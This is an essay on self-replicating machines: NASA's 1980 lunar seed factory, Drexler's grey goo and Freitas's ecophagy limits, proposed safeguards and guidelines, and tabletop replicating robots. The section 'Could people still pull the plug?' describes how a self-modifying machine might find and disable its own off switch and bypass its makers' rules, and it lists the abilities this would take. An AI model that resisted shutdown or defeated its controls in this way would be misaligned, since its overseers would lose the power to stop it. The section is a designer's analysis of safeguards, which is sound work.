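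The manufacturer's next product is an "egg" that grows into a complete set of basic industries for a developing country. The guarantee is valid only if the buyer keeps people out of the area while the egg grows. Dyson also imagined replicators mining ice on Enceladus, a moon of Saturn, and sending it to Mars.

He was less enthusiastic about Moore's idea of using the sea, because crowded machines would collide and their wrecks would pile up on the seabed and along the coast. According to Freitas and Merkle, Dyson suggested in 1972 that people might prefer to have corals and oysters collect the minerals more quietly.

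### How NASA came to study the idea

In September 1979 Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, described Dyson's idea in a speech in San Francisco. He said that 100 tons of machinery on the Moon could grow in 20 years into an industry able to make 20 billion pounds (9 million tonnes) of aluminium a year. He thought the technology already existed and that engineers could develop the machines in about a decade.

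A NASA workshop that June had compared two ways of making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. An ordinary 100-ton plant would need 6,000 years, while one that could replicate itself would need less than 20.

NASA then held a ten-week study at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980. Its leaders wanted to avoid full self-replication because it was controversial, but Frosch came in the third week and insisted that somebody look at it. Four participants broke away to form the Replicating Systems Concepts Team, which later devised the fuse robots. One was Richard Laing, who had designed the machines that copy themselves by self-inspection. Another was Robert Freitas, so Freitas and Merkle's account of these events is partly first-hand.

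### A 100-tonne seed

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) includes the team's sketches of a factory that builds complete copies of itself and a seed that grows into an expanding, disc-shaped factory. The growing factory could also build new seeds and send them to other parts of the Moon.

The seed would unfold to a diameter of 120 metres. The team divided it into eight subsystems:

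| Subsystem | What it does | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | Help the robots find their way | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into a floor of basalt slabs | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical plant | Separates the soil into useful elements | 15.3–76.4 |
| Parts plant | Casts and cuts parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly plant | Stores parts, builds and repairs machines | 6.1–7.2 |
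| Central computer | Runs the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity | 22 |

These add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, so 100 tonnes is a convenient figure within a wide range. The team chose it partly because about four Apollo missions could have carried that much, and partly because Frosch and others were already using it in public. The team also assumed a replication time of one year, then checked whether its rough designs could meet it.

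The total leaves out the equipment for making microchips, which the team's table lists at 3 tonnes. But *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, puts it at 7 tonnes.

The factory would carry its own description. The team estimated that its computers would need to store about 272 billion bits, including a map of the site. That is 34 gigabytes, an enormous amount in 1980 but small enough to fit on a memory card today.

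### What would still come from Earth

To work out closure, the team first asked whether lunar soil contains the right elements. The amount of soil the factory must dig for each kilogram of itself depends on its scarcest ingredient. For any element, the calculation is:

soil needed = share of the factory ÷ (share of the soil × fraction recovered)

The lunar soil is about 13 per cent iron but contains only 14 parts per million of copper. If copper made up 1 per cent of the factory and the chemical plant recovered 93 per cent of it, every kilogram of factory would require about 750 kg of soil. The team therefore planned to use aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt.

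The team reduced the requirement to 45 kg of soil by choosing only 18 elements. A factory with the same mixture of 84 elements as American industry would need nearly 3,000 kg. In every case the factory could get more than 90 per cent of its material from 2 to 14 kg of soil, and nearly all the digging was for the last few per cent. The team concluded that sending the last 5 to 10 per cent from Earth might be cheaper.

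The factory would also have to make parts from these elements. The *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* appendix estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. A robot would cast most of them in plaster moulds, one every 30 seconds, and a laser would finish them. Two other processes would make metal sheet and basalt thread.

Proving that this was enough would have meant listing every part and showing how the factory would make it. According to the appendix, that would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a simple system, and the entire summer study took about 10,000. The team relied instead on a list of common parts such as bolts, shafts and pipes. The list makes it fairly plausible that the factory could make its own mechanical parts, but it is little evidence that it could make its electronics. Microchips and the other vitamin parts would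 probably still come from Earth.

### How fast it would grow

The table below shows the growth from one seed if every factory builds one copy per working year. A working year takes two calendar years, presumably because the factory runs on sunlight and the Moon is dark half the time. The seed spends its first working year unpacking. The last column assumes that 5 per cent of each copy comes from Earth.

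| Calendar years | Factories | Possible output (tonnes a year) | Total imported parts (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 200 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 800 | 35 |
| 12 | 32 | 3,200 | 155 |
| 16 | 128 | 12,800 | 635 |
| 20 | 512 | 51,200 | 2,555 |

The imports double along with the number of factories, so even a small gap in closure adds up to a large mass over hundreds of copies. After 20 years, the imports total more than 25 times the mass of the seed, or about 100 Apollo missions' worth of cargo.

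The text of the study gives a much higher figure, about a million tonnes a year after "just 10 years". These are working years, equal to 20 calendar years. For this figure, the study also assumes that all the factories cooperate on each new one, so two finish a third in six months, three finish a fourth in four months, and so on.

That part is reasonable if cooperation adds no overhead, but the team's formula also allows six months for the first copy, which a lone factory needs a year to build. Correcting this reduces the output to about 455,000 tonnes. That is still about 4,550 times the original 100 tonnes of machinery, but the correction shows how sensitive these forecasts are to small assumptions.

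A population of seeds that doubled every working year would run out of room during its 32nd doubling, when about three billion covered the Moon.

### Limiting the numbers

The team proposed two controls for large factories. Each factory's program could contain a counter that stops replication after a set number of generations. In one plan, every factory builds three copies and then switches to making products, and replication stops after three generations with a total of 40 factories. People on Earth could also send a signal to cut the main power supply. The team thought this would be fairly easy because a factory, unlike an animal, makes its energy in one place.

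Smaller machines, weighing between 100 kg and 10 tonnes, worried the team more because there could be many of them. These machines might stop reproducing when crowded, or report to a central site for dismantling. If people had already lost control of the machines, people might release predator machines to take them apart.

The team argued that a steadily growing supply of predators could control an exponentially growing population of machines, provided that the predators destroyed machines much faster than the machines replicated. The predators would have to start early, while there were few machines. If the machines double every year and each predator dismantles one a day, two predators can hold 1,000 machines steady, but a million machines would require about 1,900 predators.

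Each copy must also inherit all the built-in limits intact. The team pointed out that if one machine neglected its other work to reproduce, and its offspring did the same, they might soon dominate the population. A factory with a broken generation counter would have the same advantage, as would a crab that could not receive Cookling's switch-off code.

Moore proposed exact copying. The NASA team expected some variation, however, because factories in new places would need different equipment, and it thought the program would probably get longer with each generation. It also considered whether the machines might evolve to help their relatives, and whether others might then fake kinship to get repairs.

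Imported parts could limit replication more reliably than a counter, because a factory could lose a counter far more easily than it could evolve a way to do without a missing microchip. The team discussed imports mainly as a cost, but it did suggest that manufacturers might sell "mule" factories, which lack some software or process needed for replication. It expected a black market in kits to restore their fertility.

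### Could people still pull the plug?

Designers can plan less in advance when a machine's surroundings vary more. The team thought that a machine that could reproduce and survive in largely unstructured surroundings would probably have to reprogram itself to some extent. By doing so, it might bypass any rule its makers had given it, including Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being.

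Putting the rules into fixed hardware might not help, because a replicator has to be good at handling machinery, and one that can diagnose and repair its own parts may be able to rewire them. Leaving the safety device out of the machine's description would probably fail too, because a self-inspecting machine like Laing's could still find the device.

The team therefore asked what the simplest machine would be that could discover and disable an off switch inside itself. It decided that such a machine would need at least four abilities:

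1. forming new concepts
2. inspecting itself
3. writing its own programs
4. rebuilding or re-equipping itself, especially if the switch is a physical one

A machine would probably need all four to work out how to prevent its own shutdown. The team did not know whether all four would be enough, and called for urgent research.

This list is useful to a designer because leaving out one ability might keep the switch working. But the lunar factory needs some of these abilities to do its job. The team wanted it to monitor and repair itself and to solve unforeseen problems. The team also wanted the machines to resist corrupting commands from outside, so they would have to tell an intruder's signal from their owners' order to shut down. A factory that confused the two could ignore the order even if it had no wish to survive.

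A society that depended on the factory's products might also keep it running even with a working off switch. The team asked whether people could really unplug all their computers, or shut down the agency that pays American pensions.

The team concluded that nobody could absolutely guarantee that an intelligent replicator would behave well, just as nobody could for a person. It added that machines would probably follow a moral code more faithfully than people do, but it gave no evidence for this.

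### What became of the programme

The team recommended starting with a small demonstration. A computer and a robot arm would assemble another computer and arm from supplied parts, and the copy would then have to build a third as a "fertility test". Later versions would start from smaller parts, then from metal bars and sheets, and finally from soil.

NASA did not fund the lunar factory. Frosch left when the administration changed in 1981, and the new leadership had other priorities. Georg von Tiesenhausen, a member of the team, submitted a plan for further research at NASA, but nothing seems to have come of it. In 1983 Frosch wrote to Freitas that he knew of no one working seriously on the subject. Freitas and Merkle also mention a similar Japanese plan for robots to build a lunar station by 2024, but no station was built by then.

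Later proposals are more gradual. The planetary physicist Philip Metzger and his colleagues would begin with machines steered from Earth that can make only some of their own parts. They estimated that landing as little as 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years could start an industry that eventually supplied itself, though electronics would come from Earth in the early stages. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) identifies robot automation and additive manufacturing, such as 3D printing, as the areas that most need to advance.

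Recent tests have covered much earlier steps. In March 2025 a NASA drill reached the Moon but could not dig because its lander had fallen on its side. The American company Blue Origin has made solar cells from imitation lunar soil, and in September 2025 it was preparing to test the process under simulated lunar conditions. A solar cell is far simpler than a microchip, and neither project was meant to produce motors.

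Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has worked on motors and electronics. He argues that a machine able to print both from lunar materials could make most of the rest of a robot. His group has printed motor parts from plastic filled with iron powder, which tests the design but not the use of lunar materials.

Ellery suggests vacuum tubes for the electronics, because they can be made from metal, glass and ceramics instead of extremely pure silicon. But tubes are bulky. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 of them and weighed about 27 tonnes, while the 1980 team allowed 2.2 tonnes for the computer that would run the whole factory. Modern tubes could be much smaller, but a factory that made its own would probably have to use a far simpler computer.

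## Grey goo and the safeguards proposed against it

Moore wanted his artificial plants to be small, because a small machine can copy itself faster than a large one. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined replicators smaller than most bacteria, which would build copies of themselves a few atoms at a time. "Grey goo" is the popular name for a scenario in which such machines escape and turn plants, animals and people into more machines.

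### Drexler's arithmetic

The core of Drexler's replicator is an assembler, a box with a robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring molecules to the arm, which follows instructions on a tape and bonds the molecules to an unfinished copy. A complete replicator also needs more arms, a tape reader, equipment for processing chemicals and a simple computer. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's estimate that all this would take fewer than 150 million atoms. He raised the figure to a billion to be safe. If the machine places a million atoms a second, it finishes a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as quickly as bacteria divide in good conditions.

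A single replicator could make 36 copies in ten hours, one after another. If every copy starts copying itself as soon as it is finished, the number of replicators doubles 36 times, reaching 2³⁶, or about 68.7 billion. The table continues the calculation, assuming that all the atoms are carbon.

| Time | Doublings | Replicators | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
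| 13 hours 20 minutes | 48 | 280 trillion | 5.6 grams |
| 18 hours 20 minutes | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 tonnes |
| 38 hours 20 minutes | 138 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | more than the Earth |

Drexler imagined the first replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals, and he knew that the chemicals would run out long before the last row. But the assumption that every copy takes 1,000 seconds may fail first. Suppose the bottle holds a litre of water and 100 grams of usable carbon. The carbon would last until the 53rd doubling, after more than 14 hours. If making a kilogram of replicators gives off 100 million joules of heat, a figure Drexler later suggested for fairly wasteful designs, the water would boil at about the 48th doubling, with most of the carbon still unused. Drexler thought that much better designs might waste only a thousandth as much energy. Then the water would warm by about two degrees and the carbon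 would run out first.

### What would slow it down

Outside a bottle of chemicals, replicators would have to find their own raw materials. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could reduce the biosphere to dust in days. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas 2000) was the first detailed attempt to check this. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. The paper focuses mainly on living matter because plants and animals supply both carbon and energy, while ordinary rock contains little carbon and almost no usable energy.

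Freitas began with a smaller machine than Drexler's, made of 70 million atoms and able to copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed the copying, its descendants could use up all the carbon in living things in about two hours.

Self-replicating machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to spread around the world from one place, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced places. A laboratory accident would therefore spread much more slowly than a planned attack launched from many places at once.

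A shortage of certain elements could also slow the replicators down. Some of the designs Freitas examined were about 8 per cent sulphur, compared with about 0.2 per cent for the human body. Machines that had to collect sulphur from living matter might take 41 times as long to copy themselves. Shortages of nitrogen and phosphorus could cause smaller delays. This protection is weak, since a designer could probably choose materials that contain less of these elements.

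Waste heat is harder to eliminate by design. The Earth radiates heat faster as it warms, so any limit on its temperature also limits how fast the machines can work. Using the figure of 100 million joules per kilogram, Freitas calculated that the machines would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the planet by only about 4°C. If they completed the last doubling in 12 days, the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water.

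The 20-month figure is probably too high. It implies that the last doubling releases 5 × 10²³ joules of heat, but Freitas estimates elsewhere in the paper that burning the whole biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules. If the last doubling releases half of that, it would take about two months at the same temperature, and the earlier heat-limited doublings would take about two more. People would still have time to notice, but much less time to respond.

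Slower machines would give off less heat, but Freitas thought people could still find them by sampling soil, water and air. Plants would also grow back, and he estimated that the machines would have to remove somewhere between 0.4 and 10 per cent of living matter a year to outpace regrowth.

Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined allowed early detection. This looks optimistic given his own figures for "grey dust", solar-powered machines that would float in the air and build themselves mainly from carbon dioxide. He calculated that they could cover the sky in two days, with only three and a half hours between the first 1 per cent of dimming and full coverage. Better dust monitors might detect them sooner. The defenders would then release 88 kg of robots carrying fine nets from each of a million sites. Nobody knows how to build these robots either, so the plan works only if the defenders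 have the technology before the dust appears.

Freitas thought the highest near-term risk came from replicators that consume a single energy-rich material, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in asphalt. These might be the easiest dangerous replicators to build, because they would not need the chemistry to break down every kind of living thing. Traffic would spread them, and they could do enormous damage, though they would not end life on Earth.

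Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves, while allowing computer simulations to continue. He also wanted satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots and a research programme on defences.

### Joy's call to stop

Freitas wrote his paper partly in response to "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay that Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy argued that people should give up some research in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics.

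In *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, a short talk he later expanded into the essay, Joy (2000) compared these technologies with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are easier to control because they require uranium processing and other large operations, while small groups might be able to use the new technologies. He also thought self-replication made them a different kind of threat, because a replicator can keep spreading after a bomb would have exploded once, so the harm can far exceed what the person who released it did or intended. He told Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy* that he worried less about a film villain than about a normal business venture with a disastrous, unforeseen result. He doubted that defences would be enough, because they would have to stop every replicator, including unknown kinds.

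Joy's critics mostly accepted that the danger was real but rejected his proposal to give up the research. The Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) objected that six billion people would never agree to it. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are relatively easy to detect. If only responsible researchers stopped, the most careless and hostile ones would get ahead. Giving up the research would also mean giving up its medical benefits.

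The inventor Ray Kurzweil made similar points in Communications of the ACM but proposed a compromise called "fine-grained relinquishment". Researchers would continue with nanotechnology but agree not to build machines that can replicate in the natural environment or that carry their own instructions for replication. He took some comfort from computer viruses, which had done far less damage than people once feared because defences had improved along with them. The comparison is weak because a damaged forest can't be restored from a backup the way a computer can.

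*A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) argues that Joy's forecast left out society's influence on technology. It gives the example of nuclear power, which enthusiasts in the 1950s expected to supply every home from its own generator, until protests, regulation, treaties and accidents greatly slowed the industry. It also criticizes futurists for counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy. At the time, nanotechnology was still almost entirely at the design stage, and nobody had a detailed route from simulations to working machines.

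The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could choose correctly which research to give up. According to the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that people still cannot agree whether cars have been good for society.

Brown and Duguid are right that society can slow a technology, but their example depends on power stations being large, expensive and easy to find. Joy argued that replicators might be none of these. The objection that hostile builders would ignore a ban also applies to Kurzweil's narrow ban, but his would burden legitimate manufacturers very little if they had no use for free-living replicators.

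### Factories instead of free-living machines

By 2004 Drexler thought that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. He and Chris Phoenix argued this in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper announced in *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). They also argued that manufacturers could make the process inherently safe.

Their alternative is a factory full of tiny machines, each fixed in place and built for one job. The smallest machines join molecules into blocks, larger ones join the blocks into parts, and so on up to a finished product. Jacobstein (*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, 2006) compares a machine taken out of the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket, since both would be inert. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) had already recommended a relatively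 large, self-contained factory under central control.

The factory might still be able to build another factory, so production could double repeatedly. But somebody would have to supply each new factory with power, purified chemicals and instructions.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix and Treder founded, listed five abilities that grey goo would need in one small package. Freitas and Merkle quote the list:

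1. moving through the environment
2. a shell to keep out harmful chemicals and ultraviolet light
3. a complete set of plans and a computer to read them
4. breaking down whatever it finds into usable chemicals
5. building copies from those chemicals

A factory's tiny machines need only a version of the fifth. Somebody would have to add the other four deliberately and fit them all into a machine too small to see, so grey goo is very unlikely to start as a factory accident.

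This deals with most of the accidental risk if companies do build factories of this kind. It does not deal with misuse, which a successful industry would probably make easier by giving an attacker the tools for the fifth ability. Dneprov's Cookling wanted a weapon that would consume the enemy's metal, so he would not have cared that a factory makes things more efficiently.

Jacobstein accepts that a determined and sophisticated group could, with considerable difficulty, build a replicator that spreads in the wild. Phoenix and Drexler thought there would be little incentive to build one, because ordinary weapons would be easier to make and more useful. That is a good argument about armies, which want weapons they can aim, but it is less reassuring about someone who wants to do as much harm as possible.

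Freitas expected such an attacker's machines to multiply as quietly as possible at first, then stop copying themselves and start destroying things. While the attacking machines are multiplying, the defenders have several advantages. They can stockpile machines in advance, their machines do not have to spend effort on replication, and breaking a machine takes less energy than building one. Once the destruction starts, only the stockpile still gives the defenders a full advantage.

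### Four safeguards

Engineers have proposed many ways to stop a replicator from spreading. Most are versions of four ideas.

In Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture, a central computer sends the machines each instruction, and they stop when the signal stops. The machines carry no description of themselves that a copying error could alter, but one wrong instruction from the centre would reach all of them at once. A malicious builder could take over the transmitter, or record the instructions and give each machine enough memory to store them.

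**A supplied material.** Machines can also depend on a fuel or part that does not exist in nature, like the vitamin parts of the lunar factory. A copying error is very unlikely to remove this dependence. Protection against malice varies with the material. An attacker might simply remove an ingredient that was added only for safety, but a part that is hard to make, such as a microchip, would be a much bigger obstacle.

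Freitas and Merkle describe a system that combines these two safeguards. Tiny robot arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, and their number keeps doubling until the surfaces are full. The arms need ready-made parts, outside power and signals from a computer, so an arm that fell off could do nothing.

A self-replicating machine that must carry its own description can store it in encrypted form, using a cipher that turns the whole description into nonsense on decoding if a single symbol is wrong. In von Neumann's design, an error in the description of a drill could produce offspring with a different drill. With encryption, the same error would produce no working offspring, so the machines could not evolve through such errors. Encryption does not stop a dangerous machine from making exact copies, which are just as dangerous, and an attacker could write a new, unencrypted description.

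**A limit on generations or time.** A generation counter like the lunar factory's can stop a family of machines, or a clock can stop each machine on a certain date. Suppose a counter allows 40 generations and fails once in a billion copies. Forty doublings produce about 1.1 trillion machines, so more than a thousand would have faulty counters. If their offspring inherited the fault, those families would keep growing after all the others had stopped. A limit of 20 generations would allow only about a million machines, with about a one in a thousand chance that any of them had a faulty counter. A counter doesn't protect against a malicious builder, who would leave it out.

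The safeguards work best together. For example, an encrypted description makes it harder for a change in the counter's design to pass to the next generation. Combining several safeguards could make an accident extremely unlikely, but only if they fail independently. A single design mistake, or one employee with access to the whole system, could defeat them all.

None of the proposed safeguards can constrain someone who designs a replicator from scratch. At most, they can keep legitimate manufacturers from giving that person a nearly finished one.

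### Guidelines and a ban

The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler co-founded, tried to turn these ideas into rules. It held a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, which Drexler and Merkle attended, and published guidelines the following year. The central rule is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The guidelines only discourage evolution in manufacturing systems, which is weaker than Moore's advice against it. They also call for error-free copying, encrypted instructions and records that make each replicator traceable.

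The guidelines were voluntary, but companies that followed them might get cheaper insurance and better access to the technology. The guidelines were modeled on the rules that American biologists had adopted for genetic engineering in the 1970s. Freitas and Merkle report that Freeman Dyson found the new guidelines "a bit too cautious" but thought people could relax them later, as they had with the biologists' rules.

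Freitas and Merkle, who both helped to draft the guidelines, wanted the law to go further. They call a replicator inherently safe if its design prevents it from surviving mutation or evolving, and if it neither eats living things nor competes with them for resources. They argue that national and international law should prohibit all other replicators. Against criminals and rogue states that build them anyway, they would rely on defences similar to those against disease. They are confident in this approach because people have always lived with natural replicators and now use bacteria to make insulin. But people's history with natural replicators also includes the Black Death and smallpox, which weakens the argument.

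In 2003, the US House of Representatives passed a bill requiring a study of safe nanotechnology that could cover self-replicating machines, their release into nature and possible defences. The final law limited the study to whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible for manufacturing.

Jacobstein, who led later revisions of the guidelines, worried that if the rules were too strict, countries that obeyed them would fall behind and developers might ignore them. He preferred moderate controls combined with monitoring and defences against those who broke the rules. However, an "immune system" of replicating defenders would itself be a large population of replicators. Jacobstein admitted that sophisticated attackers might turn it against itself, as happens in autoimmune disease.

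### How people see it now

Nobody has built a replicator of the kind Drexler described, so neither the danger nor the safeguards have been tested in practice. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports that Drexler himself envisions programmable factories, the size of a desktop or larger, supplied with common materials. They would not be able to make every possible object, a limit he had already acknowledged in *Engines of Creation*.

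Those who expect such factories worry mainly about what people would make with them. Jacobstein's examples include tiny security devices and large quantities of cheap, very strong conventional weapons. Grey goo is physically possible, but it would be one of the hardest things to build with the technology. Taylor and Dorin noted in 2020 that popular discussions of robots and artificial intelligence seldom mentioned machines that reproduce and evolve.

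## Robots and printers that build copies of themselves

Engineers at three American universities built self-replicating machines that fit on a table or a floor while people argued about replicators too small to see. These machines assemble copies of themselves from electronic units that people made beforehand. By contrast, the printer developed by RepRap, a British project, makes many of its own parts but cannot put them together.

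### Three trips across a painted floor

Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University had already built robots that copied themselves under remote control. In *An autonomous self-replicating robotic system*, Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian (2003) described one that needed no operator, to their knowledge the first ever built.

The robot has four ready-made units: a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a gripper with light sensors. It works on a surface of 2 by 3 metres, marked with blue lines and silver spots. Before each run, people put the units for the copy in set places. Freitas and Merkle reproduce the full procedure, which comes down to this:

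1. The robot follows a line to the right tread and grips it.
2. It follows another line to the assembly spot and pushes the tread onto the copy's controller. Magnets and shaped blocks line the two up.
3. It fetches the left tread and then the gripper in the same way.
4. It drives back to the start. Twenty seconds after completion the copy switches itself on, drives to the start as well and begins a copy of its own.

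The robot takes 135 seconds to build a copy of itself. In more than 20 trials it made a few slight gripping errors, because somebody had slightly misplaced a unit. The copies could also make copies, so the robot passed the "fertility test" that NASA's lunar factory team had recommended.

At 155 seconds per generation, including the wait, one robot could have more than eight million descendants within an hour, but someone would first have to lay out more than 33 million finished units, along with the painted floors they need.

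The robot follows a line on the floor and closes its gripper when a sensor detects something, without identifying a right tread or working out where it belongs. The copy's controller also arrives with its program already installed, so the parent passes on no instructions. This is the same approach as the fuse robot's, with three pieces to plug in instead of one.

Chirikjian's group later used simpler pieces and more of them. *Robotic self-replication* (Lee and Chirikjian, 2007) describes a robot that assembles six units in surroundings only partly arranged for it.

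### A stack of cubes

Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University used identical cubes instead of four different units. Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and Lipson (2005) published the result in *Nature* as *Self-reproducing machines*.

Each cube is 10 cm across and contains a motor, a microcontroller and the complete program for replication. Electromagnets on its faces let it grip and release other cubes. The cube has two halves that swivel against each other around its long diagonal. According to Assembly Magazine, they turn in steps of 120 degrees. Each step moves every face of the upper half to where its neighbour was, so anything standing on top of the cube swings from vertical to horizontal. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* gives the swivel as 90 degrees, which is the angle at which the tower visibly bends.

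Cornell's account, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), explains how a stack of four cubes makes another. The stack bends over and sets its top cube on the table. The remaining three cubes pick up new ones from feeding points and put them on top of the first. A stack can't reach over another of the same height, so the half-built copy has to help by bending and then standing up. Two complete stacks contain eight cubes, so people supply four for every copy.

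The robot takes two and a half minutes to copy itself. It draws power through contacts in the table, and it stops replicating when nobody refills the feeding points. Lipson told New Hampshire Public Radio's *Birds Do It, Bees Do It… Now Robots Do, Too* (2005) that the robot was still far too dependent on humans.

Unlike the Johns Hopkins robot, the parent contributes a piece of its own body to the copy. But all the cubes are identical and hold the same program, so this does not affect what the copy is like.

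Zyga (2007), in *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction*, reports that the Cornell group later tried evolving such machines instead of designing them by hand. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates and keeps the improvements, first searched for a flat arrangement of cubes that might be able to copy itself, then for a sequence of movements that would do it. The search produced three designs that worked. This evolution happens before any copying starts, and a working design then makes exact copies of itself.

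### Tiles that meet by chance

Both of those machines use parts placed in known positions. Saul Griffith, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to use parts that arrive in any order and from any direction, as molecules do in a cell. He published the result in *Nature* in September 2005 with Dan Goldwater and Joseph Jacobson, and described the work in more detail in his thesis.

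Griffith (2004), in *Growing Machines*, first tried purely mechanical tiles, with plastic latches that open and close when tiles collide, rather like Penrose's blocks. He made twelve, hooked four into two pairs, and let air push all the tiles around for ten hours. One pair fell apart within half an hour. After four and a half hours there were two pairs again, but a chance collision could have produced the new one. Griffith wrote that this was "perhaps" successful autonomous replication.

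So he built electronic tiles that could run the same rules more reliably. They are 5 cm square, weigh about 26 grams and come in green and yellow. Each has a battery, a small processor, two latches and four coils for exchanging messages with whatever tile is next to it. About 40 of them float on an air table, where jets from the sides keep them moving. Griffith put in a string of five, in the order green, green, yellow, yellow, green. Copying then goes like this:

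1. A loose tile drifts against the first tile of the string. If the colours match, it stays latched.
2. Further tiles attach one by one, each beside its counterpart in the parent. As each one joins, the previous link between copy and parent opens, so a single link holds the two strings together.
3. When the fifth tile is in place, the last link opens and the strings drift apart.

A tile unlatches from a neighbour of the wrong colour. Messages can also contain errors, so a tile ignores any message it has not received twice in a row. The latches lock by default and need current to open, which saves power but means that a tile with a flat battery cannot release its neighbours.

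Griffith stopped the experiment after three copies. He says that runs with the programmed tiles typically lasted 30 to 60 minutes. In theory the copying should speed up, because each new string can itself be copied, and attachment did seem to get faster around the third copy. But by then the four strings had used up 20 of the 40 or so available tiles. He had made nearly 60, but some were always recharging or under repair.

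News reports obscured where the pattern comes from. Than (2005), in *New biological robots build themselves*, writes that each tile's program makes it latch onto green on one side and yellow on the other, which would mean that the tiles already contain the pattern. Levine (2005), in *Machines making other machines*, says the first correct strings appeared by chance. In Griffith's account, the tiles contain only general rules, and nothing assembles until somebody adds a string, which supplies the order of colours. With five positions and two colours there are 32 possible orders, so the parent string passes on five bits of information, more than the Baltimore robot and the Cornell stack combined.

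If a wrong colour got past the check, later copies would inherit it. Selection would have little effect on this heritable variation, because a string does nothing except get copied. At most, an all-green string would run out of tiles sooner than a mixed one.

| | Baltimore robot | Cornell cubes | MIT tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made units in a copy | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| How they arrive | In set places on painted lines | At feeding points | At random, on jets of air |
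| Time | 135 seconds a copy | 150 seconds a copy | 3 copies in a run, typically 30–60 minutes |
| What the copy inherits | Nothing | Nothing that varies | The order of colours |

*Self-replicating (macro-)bots*, a 2005 post on the blog Soft Machines, argues that random assembly has more potential than the Cornell method because copying can happen in many places at once. Each Cornell robot picks up cubes one at a time and needs somebody to supply them, whereas copying more strings of tiles at once would need only a larger table and more tiles.

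### How much of the work does the robot do?

Griffith believed that his tiles were the first autonomous self-replicating machine. A year earlier, the Baltimore group had said much the same about its robot. Cornell's account mentions only two earlier physical devices, one made of Lego and one of wooden tiles. These claims are hard to compare without an agreed test of what counts as a self-replicating machine.

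Lipson and his student Bryant Adams proposed treating self-replication as a matter of degree that depends on the surroundings, rather than applying a yes-or-no test. Rabbits, for example, replicate well in a forest, badly in a desert and not at all in deep space. Their measure takes account of how good the copies are, how fast they appear, how much outside material they need and how likely the thing would be to appear without being copied.

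Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, offers a simpler formula:

degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system ÷ complexity of one part

If the parts differ a lot, Chirikjian recommends dividing by the complexity of the most complicated one. A bacterium built from individual amino acids, fats and nucleotides might score in the millions. He guesses that the robots built so far might score in the tens or hundreds.

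That looks generous. The Cornell stack consists of four identical cubes, so it is four times as complicated as one cube and scores 4, however complicated a cube is. If the Baltimore robot's controller has as many components as the other three units together, the whole robot is twice as complicated as its controller and scores 2.

The formula also depends heavily on the number of processors, because a processor is much more complicated than a plastic shell or a gear. The stack scores 4 mainly because it has four processors. If one cube's processor controlled the whole stack, the score would fall to little more than 1, although the robot would do the same work. *Concepts for 3D Printing-Based Self-Replicating Robot Command and Coordination Techniques* (Jones and Straub, 2017) reproduces an earlier formula from Chirikjian's group that also gives a machine a lower score when one module is much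 more complicated than another.

Chirikjian mentions energy as another measure of complexity, and it gives a very different result. The later Cornell cubes weigh 625 grams. Making that much plastic takes roughly 50 million joules, not counting the motor and the chip. Lifting the cube 30 cm takes about 2 joules, or 200 if the motor wastes 99 per cent of its power. At the higher figure, the robot supplies about four millionths of the energy needed to make its copy.

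Neither figure measures how disordered the supply of parts is, which Chirikjian treats separately as entropy. Griffith's table measured about 130 by 75 cm. The thesis gives these figures in millimetres, but a table that small would not have held the forty tiles. Recording a loose tile's position to the nearest centimetre, and which of 16 directions it faces, takes about 17 bits. A cube at a feeding point takes practically none, since it is always in the same place. The tiles can therefore cope with a much more disordered supply than the cubes can, although they rely on the air jets to bring parts to them.

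I would trust the ratio for comparing two versions of the same robot and not for much else.

### A printer that makes half of itself

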